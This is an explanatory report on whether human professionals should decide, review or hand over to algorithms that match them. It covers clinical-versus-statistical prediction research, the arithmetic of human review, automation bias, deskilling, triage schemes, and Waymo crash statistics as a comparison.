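# Human judges, physicians and teachers when algorithms decide as well as they do

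## The question, the two positions and the terms

Courts, hospitals and schools reserve certain decisions for trained professionals, such as whether a defendant waits for trial in jail, what is wrong with a patient, and what mark an essay deserves. Algorithms can now make some of these decisions as well as the professionals do, and a few of them better. Here, "algorithm" means anything from a formula that adds up a handful of risk factors to the large language models behind today's chatbots. When an algorithm decides at least as well as a professional, a society can leave the decision with the professional, have the professional review what the algorithm proposes, or let the algorithm decide. People disagree sharply about which it should do.

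When a patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain, someone has to decide whether the patient can go home. Most of these patients turn out to have nothing dangerous, but a few are having a heart attack. Traditionally, a physician takes the history, reads the heart tracing and blood results, and decides alone. A hospital can also give the physician an algorithm that computes a risk from the same data, which the physician can weigh or ignore like a colleague's opinion.

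A bigger change comes when the algorithm produces the decision itself, such as whether to discharge or admit a patient. A *human in the loop* makes or approves each decision before it takes effect. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes the medical version, in which an individual clinician reviews every recommendation. A *human on the loop* watches the decisions and can step in but doesn't approve each one, as when a physician monitors the night's discharges on a screen. *Reassignment* gives the decision to the algorithm and leaves people to set its goals, audit its results or hear appeals. For example, the algorithm may send patients home by itself, and a patient who objects can ask for a physician. *Autonomous AI* is any system whose decisions take effect without a person approving each one, whether or not somebody is watching.

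A reviewer who replaces the algorithm's output with a different decision *overrides* it. When reviewers are busy, their habits may matter more than the formal arrangement. A physician with forty discharges to approve, for example, may sign them all without checking. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking *automation bias*. When this bias is strong, a human in the loop adds little beyond formal approval. *Algorithm aversion*, by contrast, is the tendency to prefer a human decider to an algorithm that performs as well or better. Experiments can test whether review improves an accurate algorithm's decisions at all.

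People can also provide the algorithm's inputs. *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it* (Collins, 2018) quotes the business scholars Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson, who describe a "standard partnership" in which computers do the arithmetic and keep the records, and people use their judgement. They suggest that reversing these roles sometimes works better. A physician would rate how ill the patient looks, and a formula would determine how much that rating should count.

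This report concerns particular decisions. Whether machines should govern people is a separate question, though public argument tends to conflate the two. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, publicly denied wanting humans to surrender their free will to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, interprets the denial as distinguishing rule by machines from letting machines do more of the work and make more of the decisions that people do now. Only the second is relevant to whether a physician or an algorithm decides to send a patient home.

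### What counts as a match

An algorithm *matches* a professional when its decisions are at least as good as the professional's on a stated measure, for a stated task and population. Announcements of a match often leave the measure vague, even though the conclusion depends heavily on it.

Average accuracy is the most familiar measure, but it can easily mislead. Suppose that five in every hundred chest-pain patients are having a heart attack. A rule that sent everybody home would be right 95 times in 100, but no hospital would want it because it would miss every heart attack. A careful physician who admitted twenty patients would catch all five heart attacks but be right only 85 times.

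It also matters how the algorithm does on the hardest cases, or on those where a mistake would do the most harm. But an algorithm that does well on those cases may not do as well on ordinary patients. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study in which an AI system got between 80 and 85.5% of 304 published case conferences right, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The cases were diagnostic extremes, and the physicians were generalists who could not use search engines or consult colleagues. The result leaves open how the same system would do on routine complaints such as chest pain.

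Where nobody can look up the right answer, testers often measure agreement with experts instead. An essay-marking program scores well if it gives the marks that experienced examiners would have given. Any mistake the examiners share then counts as correct, and a program that marked better than they do would lose points for it. Asking experts to judge the work blind avoids some of this problem. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of 1,320 professional tasks, experienced professionals compared AI output with human output without knowing which was which. Margondai and colleagues report that the professionals rated the best 2025 model's work at least as good as the human's in just under half of the tasks, though their agreement with one another was limited.

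Decisions can also be judged by real outcomes, such as whether the patient was alive a month later or whether the defendant came back to court. These are what everyone cares about most, but they arrive late, and the decision affects which of them can be observed. If a defendant is jailed, nobody learns whether he would have come back. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji draws a caution for medical AI from the field of quality improvement, which has traditionally assessed care by Donabedian's triad of structure (staff and equipment), process (what clinicians did) and outcome (what happened to the patient). Ordering the right test is part of process, and although it should help the patient, somebody has to check whether it did.

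In the earliest known contest between a formula and professionals, each side did better on one measure. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess scored 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons by tallying how many of 21 facts about each person and crime were favourable according to experts. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. They were slightly better than the tally at predicting who would succeed on parole and markedly worse at predicting who would fail, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), by the psychologists Grove and Meehl. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, while the tally gave an answer for everyone. A parole board that mostly fears releasing people who will fail would choose the tally, while one that mostly fears holding people who would succeed might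 keep the psychiatrists.

The result of a comparison can also depend on the people being judged. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from only an aptitude score and a high-school record. The counsellors had both, plus personality and interest tests, a long questionnaire and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, but men's grades significantly worse.

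### From Meehl's formulas to language models

By 1954 there were about 20 such comparisons, and Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered them into a book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl asked only whether an expert should combine a given set of facts about a person in their head or use a fixed rule to combine them. The rule did at least as well as the expert in every study. Meehl had counted one study as a win for the clinicians, but a later correction made it a tie. The book alarmed clinicians and set off decades of further studies.

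The standard summary of those studies is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of separate results. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. The mechanical methods were substantially better in 33 to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16%. Neither experience nor the kind of task removed the clinicians' disadvantage. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which counts against the view that human judgement is most useful when it draws on meeting the person.

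The remaining studies were rough ties, and how one counts ties matters a good deal. In their earlier account of the same research, Grove and Meehl treated two methods as equivalent unless the gap in accuracy was at least roughly that between 50% and 60% correct. Staff in an emergency department would notice a smaller gap. Grove and Meehl also thought it fair to count ties in the formula's favor, because formulas usually cost less. That follows if only accuracy and cost matter, but defenders of human oversight say other things matter too.

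Another limit was that an old formula could still depend on human judgment for its inputs. In 1941 Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Among patients who went into remission, the scale was right 90% of the time and the psychiatric staff 52%. Among those who improved only slightly, the figures were 46% and 34%. But many of the items were impressions of the kind psychiatrists form when they examine someone, so a person still had to see the patient and fill in the form before the formula could be used.

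Large language models are less bound by that limit. They can take a history by conversation, read free-text notes and propose what to do about a case that fits no form. They have also passed many of the human scores that researchers compare them with. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares the best models with a human baseline on eleven benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems. It lists only two on which the models still fell short, repairing software and operating a computer, and they were improving fast on both.

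In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published a finer comparison, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which ranks models alongside nine tiers of human test-takers, from average people up to committees of specialists. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models ranked above all nine tiers. On one set of graduate-level science questions, for example, the top model scored 94.6% and specialists in the relevant fields scored 81.2%. On long computer tasks, models were about level with skilled generalists. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but still trailed the experts. These comparisons rest on little human data, and scores existed for only 6% of the possible pairings of a test-taker, human or model, with a benchmark. The lab thinks the science result comes more from breadth of recall than from skill at doing science.

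None of those tests involves diagnosing chest pain, deciding bail or grading a pupil's essay. An earlier post, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise*, warned that an expert-level score does not mean a model can replace experts at work, because benchmarks leave out ambiguity, social context and long periods of revision. Results are less one-sided on tests closer to professional practice. Stanford HAI reports that models score between 60 and 90% on evaluations in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. Claims that an algorithm matches professionals therefore have to be tested separately for each task.

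### The two positions

Human oversight is the present default, at least in medicine. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, made the popular case for oversight in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), asking whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them. A stronger argument than patient preference is that a decision about a person needs *accountability*, the duty of an identifiable person or body to give reasons for it and bear the consequences if it is wrong, which greater accuracy does not supply. Equitable Growth's *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2018) proposes keeping physicians meaningfully involved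 in diagnosis even after machines overtake them, partly because machine-only decisions could become hard for doctors to audit. Another argument assumes that the clinician in the room knows the patient and the hospital. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* describes this assumption but finds clinicians poorly prepared to oversee AI.

The case for reassignment starts from the harm to patients, defendants and pupils when decisions are kept from an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes. The law professor Woods, in *Robophobia*, holds that the crucial question is whether an algorithm, despite its flaws, "outperforms current methods", and attributes much of the resistance to bias against machines. (Whether that resistance is discomfort or a reason is a separate dispute.) Woods allows that some patients may gain from a human doctor's warmth, and that algorithms can deepen discrimination. In medicine,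 the boldest version comes from the physician Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and two co-authors. Their essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026) predicts that AI alone will probably give better care than physicians, with or without AI, in the thinking parts of medicine. They expect the gap to widen because AI is improving while physicians face *deskilling*, the loss of their own ability through reliance on AI.

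The two premises can both be true, and the choice between the positions depends largely on how much better the algorithm performs. If it only matches the human, reassigning the decision does not reduce errors on the measure in question, so advocates of reassignment have to argue from cost, speed or consistency, and a modest reason for keeping a human might be enough. If the algorithm is clearly better, defenders of oversight have to say how many extra errors they would accept for the sake of accountability.

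Someone can also reject a particular arrangement without taking either side. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, thinks that medical AI policy relies too heavily on the individual clinician who reviews each output. His objection concerns who does the oversight, and hospitals or regulators could do more of it.

### Why judges, physicians and teachers

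Meehl's earliest evidence came from a parole board, a psychiatric ward and a college, and the modern debate still concerns similar settings. Judges, physicians and teachers are worth comparing because a reason for keeping a human decision-maker may apply to one but not another.

The decisions of judges, physicians and teachers differ in whether they have a right answer. A patient with chest pain either is or is not having a heart attack. A bail decision rests partly on a prediction, but a ruling on what a statute means can't be checked against any later fact, and it is the answer partly because a court with authority gave it. Essay marks fall in between, since examiners share a standard but still disagree about particular scripts.

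The three professions also differ in whom their decisions bind. A patient can usually refuse treatment or seek a second opinion, but a defendant cannot refuse to be jailed, and a ruling on a point of law may bind people who were never in the courtroom. A pupil can sometimes appeal a mark but can rarely choose the marker, and universities and employers may rely on the result for years.

Errors also surface at different speeds. A missed heart attack may become apparent within hours. If a released defendant fails to appear, the court finds out at the next court date, but it may never learn that a defendant was jailed unnecessarily. Poor teaching can take years to show, and by then the pupil has had many other teachers.

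## When a human reviewer helps an accurate algorithm and when the reviewer harms it

A human reviewer who can overturn an algorithm's wrong decisions can also overturn its right ones. An accurate algorithm makes far more right decisions than wrong ones, so the reviewer has more chances to introduce errors than to correct them. Even if the reviewer catches some mistakes, the result may therefore be worse than the algorithm's decisions alone.

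### The arithmetic of review

Take a decision with two options, such as admitting a patient or sending them home. Let *a* be the probability that the algorithm is right. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and overturns a share *f* of its correct outputs. Final accuracy is the algorithm's own accuracy, plus the errors the reviewer fixes, minus the right answers the reviewer spoils:

final accuracy = a + (1 − a)c − af

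Suppose the algorithm is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but overturns only 5% of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 40 of the algorithm's 100 errors and overturns 45 of its 900 correct outputs, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%.

If an algorithm is right a share a of the time, and a reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but wrongly changes a share f of its correct outputs, review raises accuracy only if f is smaller than c(1 − a)/a. For a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors, that limit is about 4.4% when the algorithm is right 90% of the time, 2.1% at 95% and 0.4% at 99%. A better algorithm leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to wrongly change, so a reviewer whose skill hasn't changed can go from useful to harmful. When there are only two options, review raises accuracy only if more than half of the reviewer's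 overrides are right. A hospital can check this if it later learns what was wrong with the patients.

Decisions are as accurate as the reviewer if the reviewer ignores the algorithm, and as accurate as the algorithm if the reviewer approves every output. If the reviewer switches between the two at random, accuracy falls in between. To beat both, the reviewer has to override selectively. If the algorithm is right 95% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn an error as a correct output.

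Reviewers can be that selective if they have information the algorithm lacks, such as the patient's grey skin and sweating. It also helps if they and the algorithm make different mistakes with the same information. When a physician and an algorithm make the same mistake reading a blurred heart tracing, the physician approves the error. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes the correlation between human and machine errors in its model of teamwork, and cites evidence that social influence can make a group's opinions more alike and less accurate.

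The formula counts all errors equally, but hospitals consider some errors worse than others. Suppose the algorithm misses five of the 50 heart attacks among 1,000 chest-pain patients and needlessly admits 95 other people, so it is right 90% of the time. A physician who reviews only the discharges catches two of the missed heart attacks but needlessly admits 17 more people. Accuracy drops to 88.5%, but the review is still worthwhile if missing a heart attack is more than 8.5 times as bad as a needless admission.

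### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the findings apply directly to human review of algorithms. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

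That average combines gains and losses. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and the pair reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. People alone identified birds with 81% accuracy, and the pair reached 90%. By the formula above, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors on the bird task, and more if they changed any of its correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

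The overall shortfall should be interpreted with some caution. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and some of the participants were online crowdworkers rather than professionals. Part of the shortfall arises because the analysis compares each human-algorithm pair with whichever of the two scored higher alone in that experiment, whereas a hospital has to choose between them before it sees the scores.

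Newer evidence supports the same conclusion, though. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and extract results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this is a correlation across studies. People also checked only a small amount of the AI agents' work.

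Medicine shows the same pattern. Medical Economics quotes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found no advantage for physician-AI teams over medical AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 50 physicians each worked through up to six written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% for physicians with a language model and 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Emanuel, Khosla and their co-authors use results like these to argue for AI without physicians.

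### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better reader

The most detailed account of how professionals lose the benefit of good advice comes from a study of chest X-rays. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read past cases from Stanford's hospital system. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and for some cases they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimate of the probability that an abnormality was present, or both. The AI had only the X-ray but was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

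When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they moved their own estimates towards them, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong and hurt when it was unsure, and these effects cancelled out. Radiologists also took about 4% longer per case with the AI's help.

The clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. This is the usual argument for keeping a professional involved. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that someone who perfectly combined the AI's reading with the radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

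Real radiologists made two mistakes when combining the AI's prediction with their own reading. They gave the prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent evidence even though both readings came from the same image. A radiologist who notices a faint shadow and then learns that the AI also suspects something may count the shadow twice. According to the researchers' model, giving the AI too little weight would only have reduced the benefit of its advice, and some diagnoses got worse because of the double counting.

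One limitation is that "accurate" here means agreeing with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test. The results held when the researchers used other standards.

The claim that an algorithm is more accurate alone than with a human reviewer is well supported when the algorithm is clearly more accurate than the person, both judge the whole case, and the person always makes the final decision. The claim is wrong when the person is more accurate. It is also unreliable when the person has important information the algorithm lacks, because the result then depends on how well the person combines that information with the algorithm's output. The claim concerns only accuracy, so it doesn't rebut the argument that human review is needed for accountability.

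### Automation bias

Reviewers can also fail by trusting the algorithm too much. This automation bias lowers *c*, the share of errors the reviewer corrects. Researchers usually measure this bias by planting errors in the algorithm's advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

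With these figures, the formula predicts that inexperienced readers would have lowered the accuracy of the suggestions in the main set from 70% to about 62%, while very experienced readers would have raised it to about 71%. If the very experienced readers had kept the same habits with an algorithm that was right 90% of the time, they would have lowered its accuracy to about 79%. They would presumably have overruled a better algorithm less often, but only if they noticed it was better.

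Bad advice can also make clinicians less accurate than no advice. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 clinicians from 13 American states assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered their diagnostic accuracy to 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to recover the loss. This weakens the idea that a reviewer can catch errors as long as the machine shows its reasons.

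Training doesn't remove the problem either. In Lahore, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-4o, after a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Half the physicians got accurate advice throughout, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average reasoning scores of 84.9% with accurate advice and 73.3% with partly flawed advice. Bihorac describes one case in which the patient had drooping eyelids and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The advice proposed ALS instead and cited a muscle test that the physicians had never been shown.

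The trial shows that wrong advice does harm, but it is weaker evidence against human review than it first appears. Physicians who got flawed advice still put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% in the other group. If they did as well as the other group on the three cases with sound advice, they must have got about 62% right on the three with flawed advice. Following the flawed advice without review would have produced the wrong diagnosis in all three. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so some may have avoided the errors because they never looked at the advice. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have done unaided.

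Another drawback of planted errors is that the experimenter decides how often the algorithm fails. The advice was wrong in half the Lahore cases and 30% of the main mammogram set, far more than anyone would accept from a deployed system. Such trials are good for measuring how many errors reviewers catch, but to judge whether review is worthwhile, we also need the algorithm's real error rate and the number of correct outputs that reviewers spoil.

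Outside the laboratory, some reviewers do better. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians rejected a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about three quarters of cases, though one patient in ten got unnecessary drugs.

The best-known evidence for human reviewers comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate, using a risk score computed from county records. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied how workers responded when a technical fault produced wrong scores for some calls. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

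The call workers had an advantage over the physicians in Lahore because they could check the score against the caller's account and the family's records. The study compared faulty scores with those the same tool should have displayed, so it shows that experienced staff can avoid being misled by faulty scores, but not whether they improve on the tool when it works properly. The same question arises when judges override risk scores.

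### Vigilance and lost skill

People pay less attention when an AI's prediction is more certain. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, first released in 2025 and updated in August 2026, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky paid 1,501 American adults to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o supplied a probability for each statement. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement that GPT-4o rated as certainly true than on one it rated as 50% likely to be true. This drop in effort harmed their judgement only modestly. Overconfidence was a bigger problem, since 16% of the statements they called definitely true were false.

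Trust also builds over months. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI tool for finding blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the tool was reliable, or they may have started checking less carefully, and the override rate alone can't show which. Patient mortality didn't change, which is evidence against a serious loss of safety, but a few missed errors might not measurably affect mortality.

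One proposed remedy is for physicians to commit to an opinion before they see the AI's, but the evidence so far is disappointing. Bihorac cites an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while an AI grew steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. In another trial, 70 physicians scored 82% when they gave the first opinion and 85% when the AI did, but the difference was not significant.

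The order did seem to affect the AI. When it had seen a physician's three proposed diagnoses, its list included all three in 48% of the exchanges examined, compared with 3% when it went first. Hospitals that want a second opinion whose errors differ from the physician's should probably withhold the physician's list from the AI until it has answered.

Deskilling is a slower threat that reduces what the reviewer can contribute. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths. They compared procedures done without the AI before and after the centres introduced it. The physicians found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before they had worked with AI, and in 22.4% afterwards.

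That is a worrying fall, but the study was observational and covered only 19 physicians, and patients or workloads may have changed over the same months. The study also does not show that patients did worse when the AI was switched on. The loss matters most when the AI fails, or when a hospital relies on the same physicians to notice its mistakes. Advocates of reassignment can treat the loss as a reason to stop relying on reviewers, while defenders of oversight can treat it as a reason to make physicians practise without the AI.

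Using AI doesn't have to weaken skill, at least among beginners. Bihorac describes a preprint in which Chinese medical students worked with different AI tools or none, then faced one difficult case without AI a week after access ended. Among those who had started with a tool that only asked them to explain their reasoning, 24.6% diagnosed the case correctly, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI. The result rests on a single case, and the analysis left out more than a fifth of the students, but it suggests that a tool's design matters as much as whether students use one at all.

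### Sending only some cases to a person

If people improve decisions most where the algorithm's confidence is low, an institution can let the algorithm decide the clear cases and send the rest to a person. The reviewer then doesn't have to find a handful of errors among hundreds of correct outputs. Computer scientists have studied versions of this approach under names such as "algorithmic triage" and "learning to defer".

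In the fact-checking experiment, GPT-4o alone was right about 73.3% of the time. When people judged every statement after seeing its estimate, accuracy was 72.3%. Agarwal and colleagues then let the AI decide whenever it put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, and sent the other statements to people. Accuracy rose to 74.9%, and was almost the same, 74.7%, when the people handling the uncertain cases didn't see the AI's estimate. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from dividing the cases between people and the AI rather than having both work on the same case.

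The X-ray study reached a similar conclusion by calculation. Under the best policy, most cases went to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few went to a radiologist with AI help. Radiologists would be involved in about half of the cases if a missed diagnosis were harmful enough.

Human reviewers contribute less as models improve. The fact-checking researchers used the behaviour of their 2024 participants to predict what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, when it could search the web.

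| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides every case | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide every case, seeing the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides the clear cases, people the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

As the formula predicts, reviewing every case goes from slightly helpful to clearly harmful as the algorithm improves, even though the people are the same. Selective referral still helps, but by less than half a percentage point, which may not justify the cost of the reviewers. The forecast assumes that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's. It also concerns members of the public checking facts, and specialists with their own information might add more. When the researchers checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors, they found that the official answer was wrong or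 ambiguous in 12.

Referral can also apply to parts of a single case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) splits the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and the rigour of the evidence, and works out which ones a human should assess after an AI has scored them all. Human review is most valuable for aspects where people's judgements vary in ways the AI's scores don't track and that variation affects the final verdict. An AI that marks every paper too generously needs little human help if it still ranks them as people would, because a simple adjustment fixes the bias.

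Tan and colleagues found that human scores on three well-chosen aspects of a conference submission predicted the reviewers' overall verdict about as well as scores on all ten, in data on up to 3,408 submissions. But they used a language model to extract the human scores from existing reviews, which probably makes the result look better than it is. Their method reduces a reviewer's work but still leaves the final decision to a person.

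All such schemes depend on the algorithm's confidence matching its accuracy. If it gives each of a hundred statements an 80% chance of being true, about eighty of them should be true. The fact-checking researchers could arrange this because they had thousands of statements with known answers. A hospital whose patients or equipment have changed since the last check can't assume that the algorithm's confidence still matches its accuracy. Reviewers also have to be more accurate than the algorithm on the cases they receive. When GPT-4o gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, participants were right 62% of the time, but another group of reviewers might not beat chance on harder material.

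When a hospital refers only low-confidence cases to physicians, the algorithm's most dangerous errors are its high-confidence ones, because no physician reviews them. A model with a systematic bias, like the one in the respiratory-failure study, could be wrong about the same kind of patient every day with high confidence. The hospital would therefore also need to give physicians a random sample of high-confidence cases to decide before seeing the algorithm's answer. Physicians would then get regular practice in deciding without the algorithm as well.

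## Driverless cars as the standard comparison

People who want to give professional decisions to machines often point to cars. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in more than ten American cities, and they crash less often than cars with human drivers. If society accepts a machine as the driver, it may seem inconsistent to insist on a human judge, physician or teacher once an algorithm does equally well. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

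1. Driverless cars crash less often than human drivers.
2. A person who sits ready to take over adds little safety, or reduces it.
3. Society should therefore remove the driver.
4. Judging, diagnosing and teaching resemble driving in the respects that matter.
5. Once an algorithm matches the judge, physician or teacher, society should therefore remove that person too.

Advocates rarely state premise 4, though the conclusion depends on it.

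The comparison with driverless cars appeared recently in a dispute over whether AI should treat patients without physicians. The physician Robert Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, published a reply from Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler, who argue that "keeping the physician in the loop will produce more harm than good". They liken it to rejecting driverless cars and keeping people at the wheel with automatic safety aids, which they say kills 70% more people than Waymo's cars would.

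Wachter has also compared medical AI to driverless cars, but to make a more modest point. In a talk described in the Computer History Museum's *A Giant Leap*, he said that medical AI should be judged against the health system we have now, not against perfection. Someone can accept that standard and still want a physician to make the final decision.

### What the crash data show

Waymo published its latest results in September 2026. They cover 271.3 million miles driven without a person at the wheel, up to the end of June, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. According to Waymo, its cars were in 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than average human drivers would have been over the same distance. The underlying numbers are small, at about three crashes instead of 58. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% lower, and the reduction varied with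 the type of crash:

| Crashes in which someone was hurt | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. That may explain why rear-end crashes fell least, since a car stopped at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

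The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties. Waymo's researchers left out freeways and gave more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. They also raised the human injury rate, because about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. They could not adjust for the time of day, and the human figures include drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars. The comparison is fair for judging whether replacing typical drivers makes roads safer, but Waymo's advantage over sober, attentive drivers would be smaller. The age of the cars seems to matter little, since a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in recent models.

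Waymo staff developed the method. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles of driving. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) describes a letter in which clinicians cited that study to urge governments to act on the evidence. The article also notes that the study's authors work for Waymo.

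The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own estimate. The institute still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

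Premise 1 is therefore well supported for Waymo on city streets without snow. It isn't established for driverless cars in general, because other companies don't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* treats this narrow scope as an advantage, arguing that a city only has to decide whether to admit Waymo, not every robotaxi. Hospitals and courts should be equally specific, since evidence about one medical AI may have little bearing on another.

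Nobody yet knows how much Waymo reduces deaths. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically reliable comparison, so it counts deaths together with serious injuries. About 115 people die on American roads on an average day, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. At that rate, 271 million miles would bring roughly three or four deaths, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would be fairly weak evidence. Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulations, it avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but simulations can't replace a record on the road.

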